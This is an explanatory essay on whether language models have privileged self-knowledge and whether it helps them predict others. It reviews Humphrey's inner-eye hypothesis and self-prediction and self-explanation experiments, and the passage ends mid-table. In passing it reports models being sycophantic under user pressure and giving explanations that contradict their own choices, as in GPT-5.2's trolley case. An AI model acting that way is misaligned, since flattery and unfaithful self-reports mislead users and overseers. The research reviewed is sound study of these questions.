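# Privileged self-knowledge in language models and whether it helps them model others

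## The inner-eye hypothesis and what it predicts for a language model

Privileged self-knowledge is knowledge about oneself that an outside observer, however able, could not get from the same evidence. People seem to have some of it. A woman can usually tell that she is hungry without watching herself eat, but other people have to judge from her behavior. Researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything comparable. If they do, a further question is whether this knowledge would help a model predict others, such as a copy of itself, a different AI system or a person.

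In the late 1970s the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that awareness of one's own mind evolved because it helps in understanding and predicting other minds. This is called the inner-eye hypothesis, after a metaphor he used. It concerns the evolution of apes and people, and it is speculative. Humphrey opened a lecture on it by warning that he had only "arm-chair answers" to give. But the hypothesis has testable consequences, and in some ways they are easier to test on language models than on apes, because experimenters can copy a model, retrain it and look inside it.

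### Humphrey's argument

Humphrey got the idea from spending three months among gorillas in Rwanda, as he recalled on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 311*). The gorillas had very large brains but, as far as he could see at first, little need for them, since food was all around and their only enemies were poachers. Then he noticed their disputes over rank, food and mates, and decided that their brains were for dealing with other gorillas. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) made this a general claim about why primates became intelligent.

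Two years later Humphrey thought that intelligence could not be the whole answer. In "Nature's Psychologists", published in the proceedings of a Cambridge symposium, Josephson and Ramachandran's *Consciousness and the Physical World* (1980), he argued that a social animal also needs the right concepts to predict its companions. The behaviourists, psychologists who tried to explain behaviour using only quantities that anyone could observe and measure, had in his view made slow progress despite having controlled experiments, statistics and a shared literature. An animal has only its own short lifetime of experience, so it seems unlikely to find concepts that the behaviourists could not. It might be born with them, as the linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with a grammar, but Humphrey preferred to think that the animal has "inside evidence".

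When I go without food, I feel hungry and look for something to eat. Psychologists call hunger an intervening variable because it links circumstances to actions. Several things can make me hungry, and hunger can make me do several things. An outside observer would have to record many circumstances and actions and work out statistically what connects them. I notice the hunger in myself, and when I meet another person, I assume that the same feeling connects what happens to him with what he does. Humphrey compared this to the decipherment of Linear B, an ancient script that Michael Ventris could read because he guessed that the underlying language was Greek. Linear A, whose language nobody knew, remained undeciphered.

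Humphrey also separated two senses of self-observation. In the weak sense, my body is just the human body I see most often, much as a physicist who carried a billiard ball in his pocket might use it as his standard example of billiard balls. In the strong sense, I observe something about myself that nobody else can observe. Only strong self-observation gives me an advantage that a diligent outsider could not match. The distinction applies to machines almost unchanged. A language model might have a lot of self-knowledge because its training text described it, but that would correspond only to the weak sense.

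Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, imagined the two methods in competition. One early human predicts others as a behaviourist would, starting from a blank slate and collecting correlations. Another looks inward and starts out already knowing part of the pattern. Humphrey wrote that the behaviourist's method must have served our ancestors for millions of years and probably still serves most social animals. In his account, it lost out in humans because the introspector learned to predict others sooner and with less data.

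In *The Uses of Consciousness*, a lecture that shares material with his 1986 book *The Inner Eye*, Humphrey (1987) described the inner eye as a kind of extra sense organ whose field of view is the brain itself. He gave two reasons why looking into one's own mind can reveal something about someone else's. The first is that human brains are much alike. The second is that the inner eye describes the brain in terms that help predict behavior. Without such terms, the likeness between brains would not be enough. If I looked inward and discovered that a certain nerve cell fires a hundred times a second when I see a red light, this might well be true of everyone, but it would be useless for guessing what anybody will do next. Humphrey supposed that natural selection had kept only those self-descriptions that helped with predicting people.

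He did not think it mattered much whether the other party really has the feelings attributed to it. Thinking of one end of a magnet as wanting to approach another could help someone predict magnets, provided that something in the magnet (here a force) plays the same causal role that wanting plays in the person's model. The argument can therefore apply to systems that may feel nothing.

V. S. Ramachandran, one of the symposium's organizers, objected that the theory suited pain and hunger but not neutral sensations. He asked why it would matter to anyone dealing with a man who reliably reports red when he sees it whether the man is conscious of it. Humphrey admitted that he had not thought this through. His partial answer drew on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing anything yet can correctly "guess" where an object is. He suggested that a monkey with such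 damage from birth would learn to use its eyes but would find it hard to grasp that other monkeys can see. He offered this hypothetical case as an example of how the theory could have visible consequences.

Humphrey later changed his mind about part of this. *The Thick Moment* (Humphrey, 1996) explains that he had identified consciousness with introspection, which obliged him to deny consciousness to a rabbit in pain or a crying baby, and that he could not convince even himself of this. He turned to raw sensation instead. Metapsychology's review of *A History of the Mind*, the book in which he made this change, quotes him calling it "a radically new line". Korn Ferry's profile *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil* (2014) reports that he backed away from the inner-eye hypothesis in later works and came to see the main purpose of consciousness as personal, though he still granted it a social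 role. In the accompanying interview, he says that we rely on self-knowledge to understand others. More recently, he told Boag in *Feature interview* that it is central to his whole philosophy that our minds exist to give us access to other people's. He gave up the hypothesis as an account of what consciousness is but kept the claim about prediction, which is the only part that bears on language models.

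### Simulation, theory and the opposite order

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced what became known as simulation theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the theory holds that people predict what others will do using the same mental processes they use to make their own decisions. They imagine being in the other person's situation, decide what they would do, and predict that the other person will do the same, correcting for obvious differences such as skill. On this view, they don't need a store of facts about why people act as they do.

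The rival position, theory-theory, holds that people predict one another from generalizations, mostly unspoken, about how beliefs, desires and circumstances lead to action. Stich and Nichols, in *Folk Psychology*, treated this as the received view, which the simulationists were attacking. In chess, I could predict an opponent's move by simulation, looking at the board from her side and finding the move I would make, or by theory, recalling that she likes to trade pieces when she is ahead.

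Humphrey's natural psychologist combines theory and simulation. He looks inward, learns which inner states lead to which actions, and applies the lesson to other people. The result is something like a theory, but he derives it from private observation of himself. Plain simulation doesn't require this self-knowledge. A chess player can find her own best move and attribute it to her opponent without knowing how she found it. A system could therefore predict others well by running itself, yet have no self-knowledge. This makes simulation a competitor to the inner-eye hypothesis, even though the two are related.

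Theory-theorists have often extended their account to self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) reviews the best-known evidence. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings did not know that its position on display had influenced them, and denied it when experimenters suggested it. In studies of this kind, people explained their own choices much as outside observers did, as if both were using the same common-sense psychology. Alison Gopnik noted that children start to attribute false beliefs to their past selves no earlier than they attribute them to other people. She concluded that the feeling of direct access is an illusion of expertise, like that of a doctor who seems to see a cancer directly. The evidence remains contested, and all three researchers allowed that people have some direct awareness of what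 is going on in them.

*How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) develops this line furthest. It compares four accounts of how knowing one's own mind relates to reading the minds of others, and defends the one on which we learn our own attitudes (our beliefs, desires and intentions) by turning our mindreading on ourselves. Carruthers allows that we can introspect inner speech and mental images, but holds that we then have to interpret them, together with our behaviour and situation, roughly as we would interpret another person. *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness* (Everett, 2014) gives a matching evolutionary account, in which introspection is a by-product of the more useful ability to represent other people's mental states.

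Carruthers reverses Humphrey's account, in which an animal understands others because it first understands itself. Carruthers thinks the ability to understand others comes first and self-knowledge is one of its applications. On either account, we would expect creatures good at one to be good at the other.

### Access and experience

Privileged access is a way of learning facts about oneself that is not available to an outside observer with the same data and equal or greater ability. Introspection is learning about one's own states through privileged access. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror is not introspecting, since anyone else in the room could have learned it the same way.

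Many philosophers use "introspection" more narrowly. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it must concern one's own current or very recent mental states, and the process must give no direct knowledge of other minds. Some add that it must detect a state that already existed instead of creating one. Asking a model how it would answer some prompt is a question about a disposition, not a current state, so on a strict reading a correct reply would not be introspection even if no outsider could answer as accurately.

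The phrase "with the same data" also matters, because a researcher who has every number inside a model can in principle compute anything the model will do. Nothing in the model is therefore private in an absolute sense. Humphrey made the same point about people in his 1987 lecture, saying that what goes on in a brain is private only because it is inside somebody's skull. The useful comparison for a language model is with an observer who has seen its behaviour but cannot use its internals.

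None of this settles whether a system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system. Humphrey now distinguishes cognitive access to one's own mental states from sentience, the capacity for felt sensations such as pain or the redness of red. He told Boag that an insentient machine could certainly have such access, but that he saw no reason to think existing language models have sensations. Experiments on self-knowledge in language models test access, so a model could pass all of them without feeling anything, and a creature that feels a great deal could presumably fail them.

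### The parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it starts from is the prompt. To produce the next token, the model turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the lists, using the others to update each one. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. A forward pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

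Temperature controls how the program picks each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely one. At higher settings it picks at random, and less likely tokens get more of a chance as the temperature rises. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, it will always say "yes" at temperature zero. At temperature one it will say "no" about 40% of the time, so the right answer to "what would you answer?" is a distribution rather than a single reply.

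The model's weights are the fixed numbers that determine how each layer computes. Developers set them by training on an enormous body of text, and can adjust them later by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A model could therefore know about its lasting dispositions, which lie in its weights, and its passing states, which lie in its activations. Researchers probe the first kind of knowledge by asking a model to predict its own responses (self-prediction). They probe the second by planting a known concept in the model's activations and asking whether it notices (concept injection). The second kind at least has a physical path, because a model can draw on activations from earlier tokens when it computes a new one.

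Many current models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. A model can use the trace to answer a question about itself by trying the task and looking at the result, but anyone who reads the trace can see the same result. So an experimenter who wants to know what a model can find out about itself internally generally has to forbid the trace.

### Three predictions

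Carried over to language models, the inner-eye hypothesis yields three predictions.

1. Some models have access to facts about themselves that outside observers with the same data lack.
2. Models with better self-access are better at modeling other agents, and training that improves self-access also improves the modeling of others.
3. The benefit is greater the more the other agent resembles the model.

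The inner-eye hypothesis requires that models have privileged access to themselves. If models know about themselves only what a well-informed outsider could know, they have no inner eye to help them model others. A model could describe itself accurately without such access, since it may have read the description somewhere or worked it out from common sense. The test therefore has to compare the model with a capable outsider who has the same information about it.

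The claim that self-access helps with modeling others is central to the hypothesis and the hardest part to test. A correlation between the two abilities would be weak evidence, because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most things and might score higher on both for unrelated reasons. Carruthers's account, in which self-knowledge depends on the ability to model others, also predicts this correlation. An intervention could distinguish the accounts. Researchers could train one model to know itself better, train a comparable model equally hard on something else, and test whether the first improves more at predicting others. If Carruthers is right, training a model to understand other minds should improve its self-knowledge more than the reverse.

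Even then, a negative result might be hard to interpret. As in Humphrey's example of the nerve cell, a model could learn to report something true and private about its activations that has no bearing on how it or anyone else behaves, and we should not expect this to make it better at understanding others. A fair test would train self-knowledge of what drives the model's choices.

The dependence on similarity follows from Humphrey's first reason why the inner eye works. Self-knowledge should help a model most in predicting an exact copy of itself, then perhaps a close relative from the same developer, then a model from another developer. It should help less with people, though how much less is unclear, because so much of a model's behaviour derives from human writing. But similarity also helps simulation, and in a simpler way. A model that answers every question about another model by giving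 its own answer will score 90% if the two agree on 90% of questions and 55% if they agree on 55%, without using any self-knowledge. Evidence for the inner-eye hypothesis would have to be a gain over that baseline that disappears when the model loses its self-access.

### Learning about people from text

Language models differ from Humphrey's animals in a way that matters most for predicting people. Humphrey argued against the behaviourist's method largely on the grounds that an animal has only its own experience and memory to draw on, and little time, so it needs a short cut. A language model has been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It is close to the patient outside observer who, by Humphrey's account, could have managed with "world enough and time".

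Language models also learn from a different kind of data than Humphrey had in mind when he doubted that data-crunching would ever uncover awe, guilt or jealousy. Behaviourists recorded what rats did, whereas novels, letters and forum posts are full of people saying what they felt and why they acted on it. A model can therefore pick up the results of human introspection, such as descriptions of hunger, without introspecting itself. Humphrey said something like this to Boag, attributing language models' apparent insight to what people have written about their own observations.

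Early training also did not obviously favour an inner eye. In Humphrey's account, our ancestors benefited from predicting others like themselves. In its first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict mostly human-written text, and knowing its own workings would seem to help little with that. It may even begin to describe itself by applying the human psychology it learned from that text, much as Carruthers supposes that we apply to ourselves the psychology we use to understand others. A model might still acquire some self-access as a side effect or through later fine-tuning.

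So the hypothesis could fail for language models and still be right about humans. Self-access also looks more promising for predicting some agents than others. A model already has an excellent outside source on people in the text it learns from, and self-access would have to add something to that. If self-access helps anywhere, it should help a newly trained model predict a copy of itself, because there is little or no text about such a model and the copy resembles it as closely as anything could.

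## Models trained to predict themselves against models trained to predict them

To show privileged access, a model must predict its own behavior better than a capable outsider can with the same information about it, as *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues. Fine-tuning makes this comparison practical because researchers can train both models on the same examples.

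### Knowing what one knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to train models to predict themselves, made at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers trained models to estimate, before answering a trivia question, the probability that they would get it right. The models learned to do this quite well, but not necessarily through self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for everyone and a model could do well by learning to recognize those.

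To separate the two possibilities, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. Model A trained on four passes through a high-quality collection. Model B trained on one pass through the same collection, mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Only A could answer 650 of the test questions, and only B could answer another 826. On average, A estimated a 46% chance of answering correctly on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only B could answer. B's average estimates were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. These gaps are small, and they don't establish privileged access, because each model had trained on its own record of right answers and not the other's.

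Kadavath and colleagues then trained one copy of each original model on A's record and another on B's. The score was the probability that a trained model would rank a question its target could answer above one the target could not, so guessing would score 0.5. Both models scored 0.863 at predicting A. At predicting B, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Kadavath and colleagues called these results mixed but encouraging.

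The tie may hide a benefit from self-prediction. Suppose B is a slightly better learner than A, and predicting oneself also helps. Both effects favor B when the target is B, but they oppose each other when the target is A and could cancel. If the effects add, each is about 0.013. That is a guess from a single pair of models, and differences this small could easily be noise. Still, the possible cancellation is why such an experiment has to use each model as the target in turn.

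### From a prompt to a score

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on more capable models. They asked a model what its answer would be like, rather than whether it would be right. In the version they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they kept the main results, added a control and left out one negative result (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025).

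One of Binder and colleagues' prompts asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. At temperature zero, the model in their example answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, where the model cannot see that answer, they quote the prompt and ask what the second character of its response would be. They count only "o" as correct, regardless of whether Togo was a sensible choice. The list has no right continuation, and they picked their prompts to draw different answers from different models.

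They asked about a property of the answer because a model could give the answer by ignoring the words around the quoted prompt and responding as usual. They also didn't let the model write out its reasoning, so it had to choose a country and find the letter internally.

Other questions were about the answer's first or third character, one of its first three words, or whether it would start with a vowel. Some were about whether a number would be even, whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two given letters, or whether a choice would fit a description such as "wealth-seeking". Training used six sets of prompts, including Wikipedia sentences to complete and lists of countries and colors. Testing used six different sets, including lists of animals, unfinished stories and exam questions. The kinds of question were already familiar from training, so a model might learn to give the second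 letter of the next country it would list and then have to do the same for an animal.

A predictor can sometimes score well without looking at the prompt. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, for example, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time. Binder and colleagues calculated the score for always guessing the most common answer, separately for each model, task and question, and counted a model as failing if it did not beat this baseline. The baseline is at least 50% for a yes-or-no question but can be much lower for a question about a word or letter, so a model's average score over all the questions may be well under 50% and still beat the baseline.

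Training on about 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published, went from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 went from 16.3% to 37.3%. At best, the untrained models had roughly matched the baseline. Part of the improvement came from fewer refusals. The untrained models had refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer.

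The averages also cover a wide range of accuracy. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether its answer would be one of two given options 92% of the time, the answer's second character 50% of the time, and the answer's third word 9% of the time, which did not beat the baseline.

### Bringing in the outsider

Improvement with training doesn't show privileged access either, since the training examples are themselves information about the model. For the main comparison, Binder and colleagues first trained Llama to predict its own answers and called the result M1. They then trained GPT-4o, as M2, to predict M1's answers, using the same number and mix of questions, and tested both models at predicting M1 on new tasks. Llama's behavior had shifted slightly during its own training. GPT-4o's examples came from the shifted version, the same one it was tested on, so in this respect the setup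 slightly favored GPT-4o.

Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. When Binder and colleagues reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, by 16.7 points for Llama and 12.8 points for GPT-4o, and a difference in general skill can't explain an advantage in both directions. If we again assume that the effects add up, predicting oneself adds about 15 points, and Llama was the better predictor by about 2.

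GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models trained to predict it did. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points, and it was absent on the tasks used in training. Binder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out an answer and a property of that answer in a single step.

Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o would predict Llama better if it trained on more examples of Llama's behavior. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then levelled off up to 30,000. The wording might also have confused GPT-4o, because the training questions said "you" when the answers were another model's. In a control added for the conference, GPT-4o learned to predict GPT-4 from questions that said "another model" instead. Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. Later studies have used the same comparison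 to test models' explanations of their own decisions.

### Calibration and changed behavior

If a model is drawing on its own workings, it might know more than its training examples contained. For example, a model asked for an animal at temperature one might say "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, so the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. If it were perfectly calibrated, it would say "a" 70% of the time when asked what the second letter would be. The training examples recorded only the answer at temperature zero, so they contained no information about these proportions.

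Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and measured the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities. For the second letter of the next animal Llama would name, the gap was 23.0 percentage points before training, 8.7 after self-prediction training and 21.3 after cross-prediction training. GPT-4o showed a similar benefit from self-prediction training on all four properties they reported, but Llama did not benefit on every property. For whether its choice would fit a description such as "wealth-seeking", the gap was larger after self-prediction training (25.3 points) than after cross-prediction training (19.5).

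If a model works out its answer in the usual way and then takes the second letter, its replies should vary in roughly the right proportions even if it doesn't know what those proportions are. The calibration result is therefore evidence that the model is running its usual process, but it doesn't show that the model has separate knowledge of how likely its answers are.

Binder and colleagues also tried changing the behavior that a model had learned to predict. They fine-tuned the version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, with no hypothetical questions among them. This also changed how GPT-4o answered prompts outside that set. Suppose it used to continue a list with Somalia and now continues it with China. If asked for the second letter of its answer, a model that had memorized facts about itself would still predict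 "o", whereas one that uses its current workings would predict "h".

On prompts where the behavior had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama. The models lost this ability when they were fine-tuned on more of Claude's answers. The closer match to new behavior is good evidence against memorization but only indirect evidence of privileged access, because Binder and colleagues assumed that an outsider with the same data could not have predicted the new answers, and did not report an outsider's score.

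### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggested that the models simulate themselves by internally computing the answer they would give and then extracting a property of it. In their example, the prompt is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". Some of the model's layers compute "Fuji", as they would when completing the sentence normally, and later layers extract the second letter, "u". A model that works this way would need no stored description of itself. This would explain why other models are worse at predicting it, since they lack the weights that produce its answer. It would also explain why a model's predictions about itself change when retraining changes its behavior, since retraining changes the simulation too.

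A model that predicts its own behavior by simulating itself should do well on properties of a response that are determined by its first token or two, and badly on properties that depend on later tokens. A response of several hundred tokens takes several hundred forward passes, and a model that has to answer a hypothetical question immediately can't fit them all into the computation available to it.

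Consistent with this, the trained GPT-4o predicted its first word 62% of the time, its second word 15% and its third word 9%. Its accuracy on characters fell less, from 58% for the first to 39% for the third, perhaps because the first few characters often belong to the same token. Binder and colleagues also asked about longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character, the length of an explanation, and whether a film review would be positive, but most models could not beat the baseline.

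The failure on film reviews is interesting because a person could predict her verdict without composing the review in her head. Someone who knows she hates violent films can predict that she would pan one. The models apparently either had no such general fact about themselves to use or could not access it.

None of this proves that self-simulation is the mechanism. Later words are hard for any model to predict, and Binder and colleagues tested behavior without looking inside the models. They offered self-simulation as speculation and proposed testing it in a model with published weights, such as Llama.

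### Where the advantage disappears

In the 2024 version, Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model had to predict whether it would change its answer if the user followed up with "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama's behavior, scored 76.5%, so another model could learn as much about Llama's sycophancy as Llama itself did. This is likely because giving in to pressure follows patterns that show up in examples, such as giving in more often on hard questions.

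The conference version leaves out this comparison. It reports a different test, in which the GPT-4o trained on the main tasks had to detect such biases in itself without any training on them. Both it and the untrained model scored close to 50%. The sycophancy result therefore rests on the earlier version, but it is important. The model had no advantage in predicting whether it would give in to a user, which is much more useful to know than the second letter of its answer.

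Self-prediction training did not improve other kinds of self-knowledge much either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after the training and 0.49 after control training on similar tasks. Its score on one part, predicting tokens, improved from 0.26 to 0.41, but this is nearly the task it had trained on. The training also did not make copies of a model good at coordinating with one another.

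### What M1 has that M2 lacks

Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from one's training data. A fact passes their test if a stronger model, given the same data and question, fails to report it. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" is not an introspective fact, because other models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o" probably isn't one either, because the developer likely put it in the training data or the prompt.

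In the experiment, however, GPT-4o received examples of Llama's answers rather than the data used to train Llama. Binder and colleagues assumed that the examples were roughly as good. The levelling-off suggests that more examples of the same kind would not have helped, but a better outside model might have. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one outside model's failure does not prove that a fact cannot be derived. GPT-4o also had to answer without a reasoning trace. This rule was sensible for the model predicting itself, but it put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, since recalling and comparing similar cases might have improved its predictions.

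Llama's own inclination is also usually the right answer, whereas GPT-4o, when asked about Laos, Peru and Fiji, must set aside its own answer to predict Llama's. Training may simply have taught each model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and find the second letter of the next country. Llama would then do well because the same weights produce both replies, and it would not have to represent the question as being about itself. On this view, the advantage comes from how closely the predictor resembles the target. Researchers can test this objection with more and less similar pairs of models.

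This makes the result less exciting, but I don't think it makes the access any less privileged. A model can get the answer by running its own weights, which an outsider with only examples can't do. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) agrees that self-simulation counts as privileged access, since the simulated response can't be recovered from the prompt, but it treats second-order computation, roughly computation about one's own processing, as a separate condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly interprets the experiment as showing that models predict themselves better because of privileged access to the abstractions they have learned, but not as showing that they are explicitly aware of how they process anything.

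In the conference version, Binder and colleagues argue that their findings also fit the conditions philosophers usually place on introspection. They reason that the prompt fully determines what a model does, so facts about its responses are mental or close to it. They think a lasting disposition can also qualify if the model consults its current disposition rather than recalling its past behavior. The stricter reading, which requires introspection to detect a state that already exists, would still exclude it.

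The kind of self-knowledge the models gain is the more serious limitation for the inner-eye hypothesis. In Humphrey's account, a person learns through introspection that missing meals makes them hungry and that hunger makes them look for food, and can apply this to someone else. Llama learns to predict its own response to a particular prompt. This is closer to simulation theory's account, and it would help Llama predict another model only where the two would respond similarly.

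### Newer models and general tendencies

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were all released by the end of 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) repeated the training with 30,000 items on four other models, some of them much newer. They also tested whether the training helped the models describe their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different school subjects. They scored these descriptions by correlating them with measured behavior, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

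| Model | Self-prediction before training | After training | Commonest-answer baseline | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

All four models learned to predict their own answers to single prompts. Before any training, Gemma and DeepSeek were already well above the baseline, which GPT-4o had barely beaten in 2024, so the old finding that models can't do this task without training may no longer hold. But these scores don't include a comparison with another model trained on the same examples, so they don't show whether newer models still predict themselves better than another model can.

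The training barely improved the models' knowledge of their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation, that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. But no single forward pass contains information about how often the model gives in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. Training can add this only as a memorized fact, which won't extend to different kinds of situations. This would also explain why the older models could predict their first word but not the verdict of their film review.

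Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model to predict itself changes the behavior it is predicting. In further runs, they trained models on records of the models' own tendencies, and some then behaved differently from those records. Such a model may partly describe how it behaved before the training. Training can also make a model more like other models, and so easier for anyone to predict. After the single-prompt training, Llama's descriptions of itself improved on a test of discrimination in decisions about people. Predictions based only on the average behavior of other models improved by about as much, so Llama had become more typical without gaining special knowledge of itself.

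Binder and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They trained the outsider on Llama's behavior after the self-prediction training, and checked that GPT-4o still predicted its changed behavior after they adjusted for its answers becoming less varied. It did, by 36.3% to 21.3%. Any experiment that trains self-knowledge needs similar precautions, including measuring the model's behavior again after training.

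## Models that explain their own decisions and computations

A model can correctly predict the second letter of its next answer without explaining why it would give that answer, but Humphrey's natural psychologist relies on knowing the reason. Several research teams have therefore asked models to explain their decisions or describe what is happening in their activations. Most compared the results with how well another model could do the same task.

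### The reasons behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini randomly generated preferences. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They used these weights to work out which option each character would pick, and fine-tuned the models on 50 such choices per character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

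The models learned the preferences well. The weights estimated from GPT-4o's new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84. The researchers then asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the ones the models used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Reports from the original models, which had not trained on the choices, correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result.

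A second round of fine-tuning, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to generate themselves, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

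These weights are much closer to Humphrey's intervening variables than are the letters and words that Binder and colleagues asked about. A weight on ceiling height affects every choice between condos, so anyone who knows it can predict choices that have not come up yet. But the experiment lacks a proper outsider, because the original GPT-4o had never seen Macbeth's choices. A different model trained on the same 50 choices might have reported his weights just as well. A statistician probably could, since the researchers recovered the weights by fitting a simple regression to choices. It is also unclear whether the knowledge is about the model. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o something about Macbeth, as reading a story about him would. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect.

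*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a second model predict its answer to a similar case. For example, the first model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The second model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, the explanations of 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

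To test whether it matters which model wrote an explanation, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer to the same question. The score fell in all five model families they tested, most for OpenAI's GPT-5 models (from 35.9% to 31.7%) and least for Google's Gemma 3 (from 35.0% to 33.2%).

The advantage is consistent but small. The borrowed explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so a predictor apparently learns mostly which factors any reasonable model would use to assess a heart patient. Some of the rest may come from reasoning traces, which only the explaining model could access. Gemma 3 writes no such traces and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, so traces can't explain the whole advantage.

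A bigger worry is that the outsiders were a weak comparison. They were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the model's, and had no record of how the model behaved on other cases. An outsider that had studied thousands of the model's diagnoses might well close a gap of two to four points.

Explanations can also be badly wrong. In one scenario, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, the model chose to swerve, against the principle it had cited. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong.

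### Reading one's own activations

Researchers often describe a model's activations in terms of features, which are patterns of numbers that tend to appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as the names of cities. They find features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into a large set of these patterns. They then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

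In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models to supply the labels directly. They took a feature from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model in the same family as the Llama model Binder and colleagues used, and put the feature's numbers into the explainer's input where a word would normally go. Then they asked the explainer what the feature meant, and a judge model compared its reply with the existing label. In a harder test, the explainer had to describe a complete activation instead of a single feature, which it had never done in training. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation pattern would be strong.

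Llama 3.1 8B was the target every time. The similarity column compares each explainer's activations with the target's on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target | Score on features | Score on complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | identical | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared conversion | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
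| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | not measured | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

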